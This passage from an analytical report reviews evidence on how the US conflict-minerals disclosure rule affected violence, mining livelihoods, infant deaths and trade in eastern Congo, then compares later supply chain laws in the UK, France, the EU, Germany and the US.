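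Another possible explanation is that miners who lost their work joined militias or turned to crime. Bloem (2023), in *Good Intentions Gone Bad?*, favours a version of this. The GAO reports that he found the number of workers at the 3T mines in his data fell by 42 to 51 per cent. Parker and Vadheim doubt that unemployment explains the whole pattern, because more recruits should have meant more battles everywhere, and they found an increase only in gold territories. Both mechanisms could have operated together. Jobs for former miners would help prevent recruitment but do little about an existing militia looking for a new source of income.

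### Studies that start from 2010

To test their theory, Parker and Vadheim combined a map of 659 artisanal mines with a record of violence. The map came from the International Peace Information Service (IPIS), a Belgian research institute, and the record from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a database that an international nonprofit compiles from press reports, humanitarian agencies and local observers.

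They compared Congolese territories, the administrative units one level below provinces, before and after the law passed in July 2010. The "treated" territories were those where President Joseph Kabila banned artisanal mining from September 2010 to March 2011, plus a few more that the US State Department had marked as conflict mining zones. The rest of the east served as the comparison group. This method removes the effects of anything constant within a territory, such as its geography, and of events that affect the whole east equally, such as elections. It assumes that violence in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law.

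Parker and Vadheim concluded that the law increased looting of civilians and shifted militia battles towards gold. Their data ended in 2012, so they could say little about lasting effects. In *More legislation, more violence?* (2018), Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt quote Parker and Vadheim's estimate that looting became at least 143 per cent more likely, and repeat the study with data to 2015. By then IPIS had mapped 2,282 mines. The additional mines had apparently existed all along, but surveyors had not reached them earlier because of distance or danger. The first map may therefore have over-represented accessible mines, where a change in the law is more likely to have an effect.

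With the larger map and the longer period, Stoop and colleagues found these increases in treated territories with an average number of gold mines, about 47:

| Event | Chance per month before the law | Increase with average gold mining | Increase in the quarter of territories with most gold mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 12.7% | 44% | 135% |
| Looting | 3.7% | 51% | 138% |
| Violence against civilians | 11.9% | 28% | 70% |

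The percentages are increases in the chance that a territory sees at least one such event in a month. The 51 per cent increase in looting adds only about two percentage points to a chance of 3.7 per cent, and the 44 per cent increase in battles adds five or six points. Territories without gold mines showed no significant increase in any of the three.

The price of gold more than tripled between 2004 and 2015, which could have drawn militias to gold mines even without the rule. The researchers controlled for world prices and the number of mines in each territory. Riots also more than tripled in the average treated territory, from a very low level, although the evidence for that is weaker. Anger over lost work might explain the riots, which a theory about militias does not.

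Some of the harm seems to have faded. When Stoop and colleagues used the larger map with data only up to 2012, the estimated increase in a territory with average gold mining was 71 per cent for looting and 47 per cent for violence against civilians. Adding the next three years lowered those figures to 51 and 28 per cent. The figure for battles barely changed, which suggests that armed groups kept fighting over gold. Looting also fell slightly as the number of 3T mines in a territory rose, but this result was only marginally significant and appeared in only one version of the analysis.

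Bloem also compared the DRC and its neighbours with countries the law does not cover, which makes his study a useful check. The GAO summarises his result as a rough doubling of the probability of conflict in the DRC through 2016. It adds that fighting may have shifted from 3T mines to other mines, including gold mines.

### The case for a fall after 2014

Baik and colleagues think that any benefit from better sourcing should appear from 2015 onwards, so 2010 is the wrong starting point for judging disclosure. Companies first filed disclosures in 2014, when most could not trace their minerals. The US Commerce Department had no worldwide list of smelters ready until late that year.

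The study divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each 55 kilometres across at the equator, and counted conflicts in each square from 2010 to 2019. It combined three comparisons: before and after 2014, the ten covered countries and the rest of Africa, and squares with and without large industrial mines. If conflict had fallen around mines all over Africa, for example because metal prices dropped, this method would not attribute the fall to the rule. Conflicts in the mining squares of the covered countries fell by about 35 per cent relative to other regions.

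Conflict in those squares also became less sensitive to rises in mineral prices. This would be expected if armed groups had lost some access to mineral income, because a higher price would then bring them less extra money. The fall in conflict was larger in non-democracies, where Baik and colleagues had expected minerals to do more harm.

The 35 per cent figure is weak evidence about eastern Congo, however. It is an average across ten countries and is based on industrial mines, whereas armed groups interfere more with artisanal ones. 3TG mines are also hard to separate from others in the mine database, so the figure may include mines whose metals the rule does not cover. The GAO set the result aside because the analysis does not separate the DRC from its neighbours and has no data from before the law.

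Baik and colleagues' second test, which uses IPIS's map of artisanal mines in eastern Congo, is more relevant. They found significantly less conflict after 2014 in territories where 3T mining is common, and weak evidence of more conflict in territories with many gold mines. Their result for gold roughly agrees with that of the researchers who start from 2010.

### Data to 2022

*The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) extended Parker and Vadheim's method to December 2022. In treated territories with an average number of gold mines, a month with at least one violent event became 69 per cent more likely, and a month with a battle 102 per cent more likely. Before the law, these territories had violence in about one month in seven, and a 69 per cent increase would raise that to nearly one in four. The plausible range for the 69 per cent estimate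 is wide, from 43 to 95 per cent. The number of 3T mines made no clear difference.

The researchers preferred to measure whether any violence happened in a month, rather than how much, because better reporting inflates a count more easily. Their results for the number of events are less stable. In one statistical model, the rate of violent events in treated territories is 2.5 times what it would otherwise have been, while another shows no significant change. The researchers call the first estimate insignificant in the text but mark it as significant at the 1 per cent level in the accompanying table. The evidence that violence spread to more places and months around gold is therefore stronger than the evidence about the total amount of violence.

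The text also contradicts the table on 3T mines. Rockmore and colleagues sorted treated territories into four groups by their number of 3T mines, and they write that violence became more likely in the groups with the fewest and the most. The coefficients in the table are negative, at -0.176 and -0.140, which means that the chance of violence in a given month was about 18 and 14 percentage points lower than the law's effect elsewhere in the treated area would imply. The sign in the text is almost certainly wrong. The GAO's report, which contains the same table, repeats the mistake in an appendix, but a footnote correctly describes the result as reduced violence.

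Correcting this error makes the rule look only slightly better. In the same calculation, the chance of violence rose by 11 points in treated territories before any adjustment for mines. Subtracting 18 or 14 points leaves a net fall of roughly 7 or 3 points, before counting the effect of gold. Either fall could be due to chance. The two middle groups showed no significant reduction, and it is hard to see why the rule would help places with very few or very many 3T mines but not those in between. Still, these numbers are closer to Baik and colleagues' finding for 3T areas than the paper's summary suggests.

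The paper is also not independent of the GAO's October 2024 report. All four of its authors appear on the GAO's list of staff who worked on that report, and the main estimates are identical, so citing both counts one analysis twice. Parker and Vadheim, Stoop and colleagues, and this group also share much of their method, the violence database, the source of the mine map and the definition of treated territories. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each team had worked independently.

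The two versions differ in how firmly they attribute violence to the law. Commenting on a draft, the SEC complained that the GAO had inferred causes that its statistics could not establish and had cited studies selectively. The GAO changed parts of its model, which did not materially alter the results, and said it would speak mainly of an association between the rule and violence near gold mines. Rockmore and colleagues write that the law "contributed to" the spread of conflict, but the estimates support that wording no better than they did in 2024.

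The GAO separately tested eight of the DRC's neighbours. It compared each with a weighted mix of other poor countries that had similar levels of violence, income and ethnic diversity before 2010, and checked whether the two diverged afterwards. It found no change that it could attribute to the rule, whether the analysis ended in 2015 or in 2022. This is hard to reconcile with a 35 per cent fall across the mining regions of all ten covered countries, unless the improvement near the mines was too small to show up in national totals.

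### Why the results clash

| Study | Comparison | Start of the effect | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | Territories in eastern Congo, artisanal mines | 2010 | 2004–2012 | More looting; battles shift to gold |
| Stoop and colleagues | Same, with more mines | 2010 | 2004–2015 | More violence, mainly near gold |
| Bloem | Covered countries and others | 2010 | 2004–2016 | Conflict in the DRC roughly doubles |
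| Baik and colleagues | African regions with and without industrial mines; separately, artisanal mines in eastern Congo | After 2014 | 2010–2019 | Less conflict in mining regions and near 3T; perhaps more near gold |
| Rockmore and colleagues, same analysis as the GAO's | Territories in eastern Congo, artisanal mines | 2010 | 2004–2022 | More violence near gold; no clear 3T effect |

The starting date probably matters most. Suppose that a treated territory and a comparison territory had these numbers of violent events a year (the figures are invented):

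| | 2007–2009 | 2011–2013 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated territory | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Comparison territory | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A researcher who starts from 2010 compares 10 events a year with an average of 25 afterwards and reports that violence rose by 150 per cent. A researcher whose data begin after the law passed, and who starts from 2014, compares 30 events a year with 20 and reports that violence fell by a third. Both calculations are correct, but the treated territory still has twice as much violence as before the law.

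Bloem's result supports this explanation. Like Baik and colleagues, he compared covered countries with others, but he started from 2010 and found a rise in violence.

Whether the law made eastern Congo safer is better judged from 2010, when it passed, than from 2014, when companies first filed reports. Kabila's ban began within two months of the law, and in 2011 large electronics companies stopped buying from smelters that could not vouch for their ore. Measuring from 2014 tests only whether annual reporting improved matters after buyers had left. Even then, a fall in violence after 2014 might be a recovery that would have happened anyway. M23 captured the capital of North Kivu in 2012, and Congolese and UN forces defeated it in 2013, so the years just before the first filings were unusually violent in part of the region. Rockmore and colleagues' graphs show more violence in treated territories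 than in the others from 2010 onwards, with no visible jump in 2014.

Starting from 2010 has a drawback too, because it mixes the effects of the law with those of Kabila's ban. The ban covered most of the treated territories, so comparing them with the rest of the east cannot separate the two. The GAO treats the ban as a response to the law and so as part of its effect. Stoop and colleagues cite scholars who suspect that the government had its own reasons for the ban, such as removing unlicensed miners from land it had promised to industrial companies. If these scholars are right, some of the violence that these studies attribute to the US law resulted from the Congolese government's own decision to impose the ban.

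Industrial mines may also have become safer for reasons unrelated to disclosure. Mining companies protect them with guards, soldiers and mining police. The same three researchers found in *Artisanal or Industrial Conflict Minerals?* (2019) that battles between armed groups became less frequent as industrial mining expanded, according to the GAO's summary. Conflict around industrial mines could therefore have fallen because of better security there, even if militias still tax artisanal pits.

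Changes in reporting explain less than one might expect. The Kivu Security Tracker began recording violence in eastern Congo in 2017 and supplied 6 per cent of ACLED's events there that year and 38 per cent in 2018. Rockmore and colleagues warn that this probably inflated the later figures that Baik and colleagues used. But extra reports make violence seem to rise, so they can't account for the fall that Baik and colleagues found near 3T mines. Rockmore and colleagues' result for gold hardly changed when they removed events that only the tracker had reported, or when they ended the data in 2016. The GAO cites a survey in which villagers remembered more conflict in 2010 and 2011, just after the law, than ACLED had recorded, so better reporting is unlikely to explain the early rise.

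### Did armed groups leave the 3T mines?

Supporters of the law, such as the Enough Project, argue that it achieved its immediate aim because armed groups lost money and left many 3T mines. Parker and Vadheim quote advocates who claimed, two years after the law passed, that it had helped cut armed groups' profits from the 3T by 65 per cent. The Enough Project had estimated those groups' 2008 income at about $134 million from the 3T and $50 million from gold, so a cut of that size would have hurt them badly.

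Other observers also saw an improvement at 3T mines. In a 2017 cable cited by the GAO, the State Department reported that tracing schemes had reduced crime and the presence of armed groups around 3T sites, but conflict around gold sites had not decreased. When IPIS visited 829 mines between 2021 and April 2023, it found interference by armed groups, army units or criminal networks at 35 per cent of 3T sites and 55 per cent of gold sites. The 3T figure looks better than the one from before the law, when surveyors found armed men at about half of all mines. However, the surveys covered different mines.

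None of this contradicts the studies that found more violence. Parker and Vadheim argue that armed groups turned to looting and fighting over gold because they lost income from the 3T, so evidence that the law hurt them financially supports the first step of that explanation. A 2020 study that the GAO cites found that households in areas with tracing schemes did not report feeling more secure, although they did report less interference by undisciplined soldiers and more visits from state mining agents.

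The gains at 3T mines were also fragile. UN experts reported in December 2023 that due diligence for the 3T had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu. By June 2024 they had named M23 among the groups that controlled the trade there.

Many scholars of the region think the campaign misunderstood the war from the start, and a group of 70 academics and other experts said so in a 2014 open letter. Stoop and colleagues, who quote the letter, cite an estimate that only 8 per cent of the region's conflicts are over natural resources. Many of the others are over land, political power and ethnicity. RealClearWorld's *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo* (2025) similarly blames advocates for believing that smartphone minerals both motivated and fuelled the violence.

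The argument about motive is stronger than the argument about fuel. Armed groups' other sources of money, including roadblocks, kidnapping and the trade in charcoal, cannabis and palm oil, may not replace a rich mine. UN experts estimated in 2022 that M23 earned $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods through one crossing on the Ugandan border. It later earned about thirty times as much, $800,000 a month, by taxing coltan.

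Losing that income would probably hurt M23, but it might not end the rebellion, because M23 also receives weapons, troops and supplies from Rwanda. State Department officials told the GAO the group would fail without Rwanda's support. Rwanda supports M23 partly for minerals, but also because of its rivalry with Uganda and its hostility to a Hutu militia in eastern Congo. Experts on the region told the GAO they would not expect a disclosure rule alone to reduce violence much.

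## How did buyers and traders respond, and who was harmed?

Many buyers stopped taking 3T minerals from eastern Congo before the SEC adopted the US rule. Tin exports from North Kivu had fallen by 90 per cent by May 2011, more than a year earlier. Miners with no connection to a militia lost their income, and infant deaths near the mines probably rose. Some of the ore still reached world markets through traders who hid its origin.

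### Why buyers left

Seay (2012), in *What's Wrong with Dodd-Frank 1502?*, describes how the de facto boycott began. The Electronic Industry Citizenship Coalition, whose members included large electronics companies, required smelters to show from April 2011 that their ore was conflict-free. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had been buying up to 80 per cent of eastern Congo's tin, could not guarantee that every sack would be tagged, so it stopped buying from the DRC. Only three of the 25 exporters in Goma, the capital of North Kivu, were still operating, and they sold mainly to Chinese buyers.

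The smelter's decision made commercial sense even if most Congolese ore was clean. Suppose a smelter saves $20,000 a year by buying from a Congolese cooperative instead of a mine in Peru, but checking the cooperative costs $30,000 a year (both figures are invented). The smelter will buy in Peru whether the cooperative has a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of paying a militia, because it would have to pay for the check either way. This is over-compliance, which means refusing more suppliers than a rule requires because checking them costs more than losing them.

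Many of the mines that buyers abandoned probably had no armed groups. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, counted 213 3T mines in the zone that buyers avoided, and armed groups were present at only 34 per cent of them before the law.

Buyers could also manage without the region's tin and tungsten. According to Moreau-Kastler, the DRC and its neighbours supplied only 3.6 per cent of the world's tin and 2.9 per cent of its tungsten between 2006 and 2009, but 34 per cent of its tantalum, which was much harder to replace. Capacitor makers need ore that is already being mined, so the region's share of supply matters more to them than the DRC's share of reserves. Seay plays down the DRC's importance by citing an estimate that it holds only 7 or 8 per cent of world tantalum reserves.

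Uncertainty probably made matters worse, because until August 2012 nobody knew what proof the SEC would accept. A company that paid for checks in 2011 might have had to pay for different ones later. Advocates of the law argued that it could not have caused the lost trade because it had not yet taken effect. Seay rejects this because the smelter was preparing for rules that everyone expected.

### The Congolese government's own ban

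Both buyers and the Congolese government stopped the trade. In September 2010, President Kabila banned artisanal mining in North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema. He lifted the ban on 10 March 2011, three weeks before the electronics companies' deadline for smelters. Official 3T exports from these provinces fell to zero during the ban, although some mining continued.

The ban and the boycott were only three weeks apart, so researchers can hardly separate their effects. Parker and colleagues treat everything from July 2010 to 2013 as a single disruption, reasoning that the law probably triggered both. Seay is more certain, writing that the ban obviously would not have happened without the law, but she also says that Kabila's reasons are unknown. He may have wanted to look tough on militias before the November 2011 election, or to put his own army in control of the mines. Tin exports from Katanga,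 a province further south, rose during this period, but this doesn't help separate the effects, because Katanga was exempt from the ban and mostly outside the area that worried buyers.

The length of the decline is better evidence. According to Moreau-Kastler's figures, the volume of 3T exports from the DRC and its neighbours fell to 60 per cent of its 2009 level in 2011 and did not fully recover until 2017. A six-month ban in three provinces could explain much of the fall in 2011, but not six years of lower exports from a whole region. Buyers probably caused most of the later loss.

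The ban alone caused some of the harm. While it was in force, the Congolese army took over mines that had previously had no soldiers, such as those at Kamituga in South Kivu. The army would not have moved in just because Western buyers left the region.

### Lost work

Seay reports that the boycott and the ban put from tens of thousands to 2 million people out of work. No survey supports either end of this range. The higher figures come from Congolese civil society groups, which estimated that 1 to 2 million miners and other workers in the mining trade had lost their jobs. Seay allows five or six dependants for each and concludes that the law may have hurt 5 to 12 million people.

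The top of the range, two million, is probably too high. Parker and colleagues cite a 2007 estimate that eastern Congo had 710,000 to 860,000 artisanal miners, and many of them dug for gold, which continued to sell. Two million people could have lost work only if porters, traders and others who depended on the mines far outnumbered the miners. The GAO reports Bloem's finding that the workforce at 3T mines roughly halved, which would be consistent with a few hundred thousand lost mining jobs at most.

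The harm extended well beyond the miners. In some mining towns people paid for goods with minerals, and a teaspoon of coltan could cover a child's school fees. Shabunda and Walikale had no usable roads, and the planes that collected their ore also brought in petrol, salt and candles. When the planes stopped coming, even people with money could not buy these things. Shopkeepers, hairdressers and seamstresses lost customers. Some miners switched to gold, but Seay says that the only other choices in most places were subsistence farming and joining a militia.

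Campaigners had foreseen that miners would lose work. An earlier bill, the Conflict Minerals Trade Act, included help for mining communities, but Section 1502 did not. Seay recommended giving immediate help with school and medical costs, phasing in the rule over three years, and employing former miners in the tracing schemes. A slower start would have addressed the cause of the boycott as well as its effects, because mines would have had time to get tags before buyers demanded them.

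### Infant deaths near the mines

Parker and colleagues concluded that the law raised infant mortality near targeted mines by at least 143 per cent, from 60 deaths per 1,000 births to 146. If that is right, the law caused the deaths of many more children than anyone has claimed it saved. The evidence that deaths rose is fairly good, but the size of the increase is doubtful.

The data came from a health survey in 2013 and 2014 that asked mothers when their children were born and whether any had died. The researchers studied 7,697 births between 2007 and 2012 in 201 villages. They counted a village as near a mine if it was within 20 kilometres of a 3T mine that was operating before the law. The targeted zone was the same as in Parker and Vadheim's study of violence.

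Inside the zone, they then compared villages near 3T mines with villages further away, before and after the law. They made the same comparison outside the zone and subtracted one result from the other, to allow for anything that affected 3T mining everywhere, such as the rising price of tin.

| | Villages near a 3T mine | Villages further away | Change in infant deaths near mines, relative to villages further away |
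|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the targeted zone | 23 villages, 992 births | 67 villages, 2,507 births | 26 more per 1,000 |
| Outside the zone | 4 villages, 160 births | 107 villages, 4,038 births | 60 fewer per 1,000 |

The difference between 26 more and 60 fewer is 86, and adding 86 to the original 60 gives 146. Nobody observed a rate of 146, and the study's graphs of yearly death rates go no higher than about 110.

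More than two-thirds of the estimated effect therefore comes from a fall in infant deaths in four villages outside the zone. At the survey's average death rate, 160 births would include about a dozen deaths over six years, so a few deaths more or fewer would change the result a great deal. In this version of the analysis, the fall in those villages could also be due to chance. Parker and colleagues think high tin prices made families there richer and their babies healthier, and that the targeted villages would have gained in the same way without the law. Some gain is plausible, but the targeted villages started at 60 deaths per 1,000, so a fall of 60 would have meant almost no infant deaths, which has not happened anywhere in the world.

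The comparison inside the zone is more believable. It gives 26 extra infant deaths per 1,000 births, an increase of 43 per cent. The researchers ran six versions of their analysis, and this estimate ranged from 22 to 46 extra deaths per 1,000 births.

The headline estimate is also in doubt because neighbouring villages share epidemics and roads, so they do not provide fully independent evidence. When the researchers allowed for this by grouping villages into territories, a result that large had a 14 per cent probability of arising by chance. Four of the other five versions of the estimate remained statistically significant.

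Several other results make it more likely that the loss of mining income caused deaths. The effect on deaths was weaker in villages further from the mines and stronger in villages with more mines. It did not appear near gold mines, which kept their buyers. Mothers near the targeted 3T mines were 18 percentage points less likely to sleep under a mosquito net than the trend elsewhere would predict, perhaps because they could no longer afford one. Violence does not seem to explain the deaths, since the estimate barely changed when the researchers accounted for fighting near each village.

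Infant deaths also rose near mines without armed groups. Families who depended on these mines lost their income, although buyers had no reason to leave.

The study's results cannot show how many of the deaths resulted from the boycott and how many from Kabila's ban, which helped to define the targeted zone. The effect remained when the researchers left out children born in 2010. Kabila had lifted the ban before most of the 2011 and 2012 births, so the boycott probably caused much of the harm. However, some of these children's mothers were pregnant during the ban and may have run out of savings then.

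### How far trade fell, and where it went

Moreau-Kastler estimates that 3T exports from the DRC and its neighbours fell by 76.5 per cent. She used trade data from 2006 to 2017 to compare these exports with the region's exports of other minerals, such as copper and cobalt, and with the rest of the world's exports of both 3T and other minerals.

The figure measures the value of 3T exports relative to other minerals, whose exports were growing, so it does not mean that three-quarters of the ore stopped moving. It also leaves out sales to what Moreau-Kastler calls legal havens, places whose laws make it easy to hide who owns a company or where goods come from. She estimates a fall of about 58 per cent for all destinations together, but the data are too variable to rule out chance.

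Still, the law changed trade far beyond the United States. Exports to the US fell by 64 per cent on the same relative measure, and exports to Japan, China and Indonesia, where many smelters supply American companies, fell by similar amounts. Other producing countries sold 22 per cent more. Moreau-Kastler likens the effect to a 25 per cent tariff on the region's ore. That is probably too low, because if exports fall by about 5 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in cost, as she assumes, a 76.5 per cent cut in exports would require a tariff of about 34 per cent.

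Part of the trade moved to legal havens, whose share of the region's 3T exports by volume rose from 41 per cent before 2010 to 56 per cent afterwards. In 2013 UN experts identified a coltan trader called King Wood, whose headquarters was a letterbox building in Hong Kong, but could not find its owners or customers. Dubai recorded a metal's last country of transit as its origin, so a refiner there could buy Congolese metal without having to ask about the mine.

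The policy note by Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin attributes 24 per cent of the fall in exports to a change of route, but elsewhere it describes the figure as a share of the trade. The working paper makes clear that it is a share of the fall, and its January 2026 version reduces it to 18 per cent.

For every $100 worth of ore that ordinary destinations would have bought without the law, they bought $23.50 worth with it, a fall of $76.50. According to Moreau-Kastler's model, they would have bought about $37.20 worth if no havens had drawn trade away. Havens therefore account for $13.70 of the fall, or 18 per cent. An earlier draft's figure of 24 per cent seems to have been an arithmetical mistake, because the numbers in that draft also give 18.

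Not all of this 18 per cent was necessarily evasion. The trade moved mainly to Switzerland, Luxembourg, Liechtenstein and Malaysia, which have metal industries. Hong Kong and Dubai, trading hubs where one would expect to find letterbox companies, bought less, as did the United States. A smelter can hide the origin of ore by mixing it, but a Malaysian smelter that bought properly tagged ore from a clean mine would look the same in trade statistics. The best evidence of evasion is that the havens began to export relatively more 3T to countries where American companies had many suppliers, although no one has traced individual shipments along this route.

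The timing suggests that traders needed time to adapt. Exports to ordinary destinations fell as soon as Congress passed the law, but the shift to legal havens became clear only after the SEC published its rule in 2012.

People who stayed in the trade earned less. Moreau-Kastler's model implies that the law cut the price of 3T ore at the mine by 16.45 per cent, and that the cut would have been about 2.5 percentage points larger without the havens. These figures are calculated because nobody recorded prices at every pit, but other evidence also suggests that prices fell. Researchers in the region reported large falls in local prices while world prices of tantalum and tungsten rose to two or three times their 2009 level, and Parker and colleagues cite reports that Chinese companies bought eastern Congolese ore at heavy discounts. Some of the lost money would otherwise have gone to militias and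 some to miners' families, but trade data cannot show how much each of them lost.

### False tags and the cases against Apple

The gap between local and world prices gave traders a reason to cheat. Untagged ore was cheap because few buyers would take it, but the same ore with a tag could sell for close to the world price. False tags became more valuable as buyers insisted more strictly on tagged ore.

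Global Witness alleged in its 2022 investigation *The ITSCI Laundromat* that ore from mines that had not passed inspection, including some with militias or child workers, was receiving ITSCI's tags in the DRC. ITSCI rejected the allegations. When traders later mixed coltan smuggled from Rubaya with Rwandan ore, even an honest agent in Rwanda could tag a sack without knowing that M23 had taxed some of the ore in it.

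These weaknesses have led to legal action against Apple. In December 2024 the Congolese government filed criminal complaints against Apple subsidiaries in France and Belgium, accusing them of using ore laundered through international supply chains. French prosecutors dropped the case in February 2025 for lack of evidence, while a Belgian investigating judge took up the other complaint. In November 2025 International Rights Advocates, an American campaign group, sued Apple in Washington under consumer protection law, arguing that it had misled customers about its minerals. Apple denies wrongdoing and says it has ordered suppliers to stop buying from the DRC and Rwanda.

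Cases like these may discourage companies from using conflict ore, but they also make it riskier to buy from the region at all. A company that relies on tags can end up in court if the tags turn out to be false. It can avoid that risk by buying its tantalum in Australia, and nobody can sue it for the business that Congolese miners lose as a result.

### Who can get round a boycott

Checks are supposed to separate clean suppliers from those that pay armed groups. When checking a whole region costs more than its trade is worth to buyers, they stop buying from both. A clean cooperative then cannot easily return to the market, because it needs an inspector to visit, an agent to tag its sacks and a smelter willing to take the risk. It may not be able to pay for any of these after losing its main customer.

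Militias and experienced smugglers have more options than honest miners. They know the border crossings and which officials take bribes, and they can sell to a trader who will mix the ore or falsify its origin. A boycott makes this more profitable, because the trader can buy at the depressed local price and sell at the world price. Buyers who leave may therefore hurt honest miners more than the people the law was aimed at, and the ore that still reaches those buyers becomes harder to trace.

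## What did later supply chain laws change?

Later laws made companies act on abuses as well as report them, and under some of them companies risked fines, damages or the loss of goods at the border. The US ban on goods from Xinjiang has stopped thousands of shipments. European laws have led to published plans, complaints and some court rulings, but nobody has shown that these laws improved conditions for workers. The EU cut back its main law more than three years before companies had to follow it, and Germany was barely enforcing its own by August 2026. None of these laws clearly requires a company to check what customers do with its products.

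### Five kinds of pressure

| Law | What a company must do | What happens if it fails | How far it looks downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Modern Slavery Act (2015) | Publish a yearly statement on slavery in its business and supply chains | A court can order it to publish | Not at all |
| French duty of vigilance law (2017) | Publish and carry out a plan against serious harm by itself, its subsidiaries and its regular suppliers | A court can order a better plan, and victims can sue for damages | Does not mention customers |
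| EU Conflict Minerals Regulation (2017, applied since 2021) | Check the suppliers of imported 3TG ores and metals, and have the checks audited | National authorities can order corrections | Not at all |
| German Supply Chain Act (2021, applied since 2023) | Look for risks, take complaints and act on abuses, mainly in its own business and at direct suppliers | Fines, and exclusion from public contracts | As far as delivery to the customer |
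| US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (2021, applied since 2022) | Prove that imports have no link to Xinjiang, or that nobody made them with forced labour | Customs officers refuse the goods | Not at all |

The British law requires the least. It covers businesses with annual sales of at least £36 million, and a company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps against slavery. Yet an independent review for the British government estimated in 2019 that about 40 per cent of the companies covered were not complying at all. Writing such a statement takes almost no effort, so the most likely explanation is that companies did not expect anyone to check.

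In France, a union sued the postal group La Poste over its vigilance plan. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered the company to map its risks more precisely. This was the first judgment on the substance of such a plan, and an appeal court upheld it in June 2025. The judges did not prescribe particular safety measures. Victims who want damages have a harder task, because they must prove that a better plan would have prevented their injury, which would be very difficult for a miner hurt several tiers up the supply chain.

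The EU's minerals regulation applies closer to the smelters in the supply chain than Section 1502 does. It covers firms that import ores and metals above a yearly volume, so a company that imports finished phones has no duties under it. It also covers high-risk areas anywhere in the world, while the US rule covers only ten countries. The European Commission's *Glossary of technical terms* explains that importers can skip their own audit if they show that their smelters comply, and that the regulation does not require anyone to become "conflict-free". It aims for companies to keep buying from risky areas with care. No study has measured whether they do, and the regulation's effect would be hard to isolate because American customers had already been pressing the same smelters for a decade when it began to apply.

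Critics of the German act say that it drove buyers out of poor countries. iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung*, from the newsletter of a business-funded economic institute in Cologne, reports that German goods imports from developing countries fell by 22 per cent in 2023, the act's first year. That figure alone does not show that the law caused any of the fall, because German imports overall fell by about 10 per cent that year, partly because energy became cheaper, and the act covered only companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany. The threshold dropped to 1,000 in 2024, so researchers could test whether companies above 3,000 employees left first and those between 1,000 and 3,000 followed a year later.

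Supporters have a similar problem. *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz* (2026), by the German campaign and aid organisations Germanwatch and Misereor, rejects the charge that the act is only a reporting exercise. It argues that workers and human rights defenders around the world use the act to claim their rights. Such cases show that people can use the complaints procedure, but not how often conditions improved or whether they would have improved anyway.

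### Who has to prove what

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act reverses the burden of proof. The Chinese government has put Uyghurs and other minorities in the Xinjiang region into forced labour programmes, and the Act presumes that anything made there, even in part, is a product of forced labour. It presumes the same of goods from companies on a US government list. If customs officers detain a shipment, the importer can show that its supply chain does not include Xinjiang or a listed company. Otherwise it needs "clear and convincing" evidence that no forced labour was involved, which is nearly impossible to gather in a region where auditors cannot work freely.

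By August 2025, US customs officers had stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth nearly $3.7 billion and refused entry to more than 10,000 of them, according to the US government's count. The stopped shipments made up roughly 0.04 per cent of US imports by value over the period. The count leaves out goods that importers never ordered because they expected to lose them, which may be the Act's larger effect. It also does not measure whether fewer people in Xinjiang work under coercion. A solar panel manufacturer can comply by using silicon made without forced labour in the panels it sends to America and Xinjiang silicon in those it sells elsewhere. This would shift where the Xinjiang silicon is sold without reducing forced labour.

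The burden of proof probably affects companies more than the size of the penalty does. Under Section 1502, a company that cannot tell where its tantalum came from can say so and carry on, as most companies that investigate do. An importer that cannot tell whether its cotton came from Xinjiang loses the shipment, so it has to pay for tracing or change suppliers.

A large maximum fine deters companies less if they don't expect to pay it. Suppose a law allows a fine of €45 million, checks would cost a company €500,000, and the company thinks it has a one in a thousand chance of being fined (these figures are invented). The expected fine is €45,000, so a company that cares only about money would skip the checks. If the chance rose to one in fifty, the expected fine would be €900,000 and the company would do them. On this reasoning, a modest fine from a regulator with enough staff to enforce it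 can achieve more than a huge fine that nobody imposes.

The presumption also has a drawback, because it makes companies leave. That effect is easier to defend in Xinjiang, where the state runs the labour programmes and buyers can't reliably identify factories without forced labour. In eastern Congo, the same rule would have shut out the many mines with no armed group, as the boycott did.

### Germany's unenforced law

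The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) enforces the German act and can impose fines, which reach millions or more for the largest companies. In September 2025 the government drafted a bill to weaken the act until EU rules replace it. The bill, published as the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes*, would remove the duty to report but keep the duty to document checks internally. According to heise online's *Ministry of Economic Affairs effectively abolishes supply chain law*, the bill would also abolish nine of the thirteen offences that can lead to a fine.

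The economics ministry relaxed enforcement before parliament acted on the bill. Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the ministry told BAFA on 26 September 2025 to pursue only "serious" violations, and that the online form for companies' annual reports has been out of service since 7 November. heise online reports that the ministry also ordered BAFA to stop checking reports and to drop fine proceedings for the offences the bill would abolish.

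The Bundestag debated the bill in January 2026 but had not voted on it by 19 August, when the broadcaster ZDF published the ZDFheute investigation *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*. The act was still fully in force. Of the 101 posts planned for BAFA's supply chain department, 83 were filled, and only 38 of those staff worked on supply chain control. The act covers several thousand companies, so each of the 38 had perhaps a hundred to monitor. In an internal letter, the ministry welcomed BAFA's use of the department's staff for other work. Jannika Jahn, a professor of public law at Trier, told ZDF that the rule of law is at stake if an authority no longer has enough staff to enforce a statute.

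So a German company still had to look for risks, run a complaints system and respond to abuses, but it had little reason to fear a fine. Most American companies kept up their due diligence after the SEC's staff stopped insisting on it in 2017, and German companies may do the same, at least where customers or investors ask for it.

In July 2026 the governing coalition agreed to replace the act with the EU's rules, without additions. *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026) reports that only about 150 companies would then have to check their supply chains. The coalition wanted to make the change in autumn 2026, although the EU's deadline is July 2028.

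### What Omnibus I left of the EU directive

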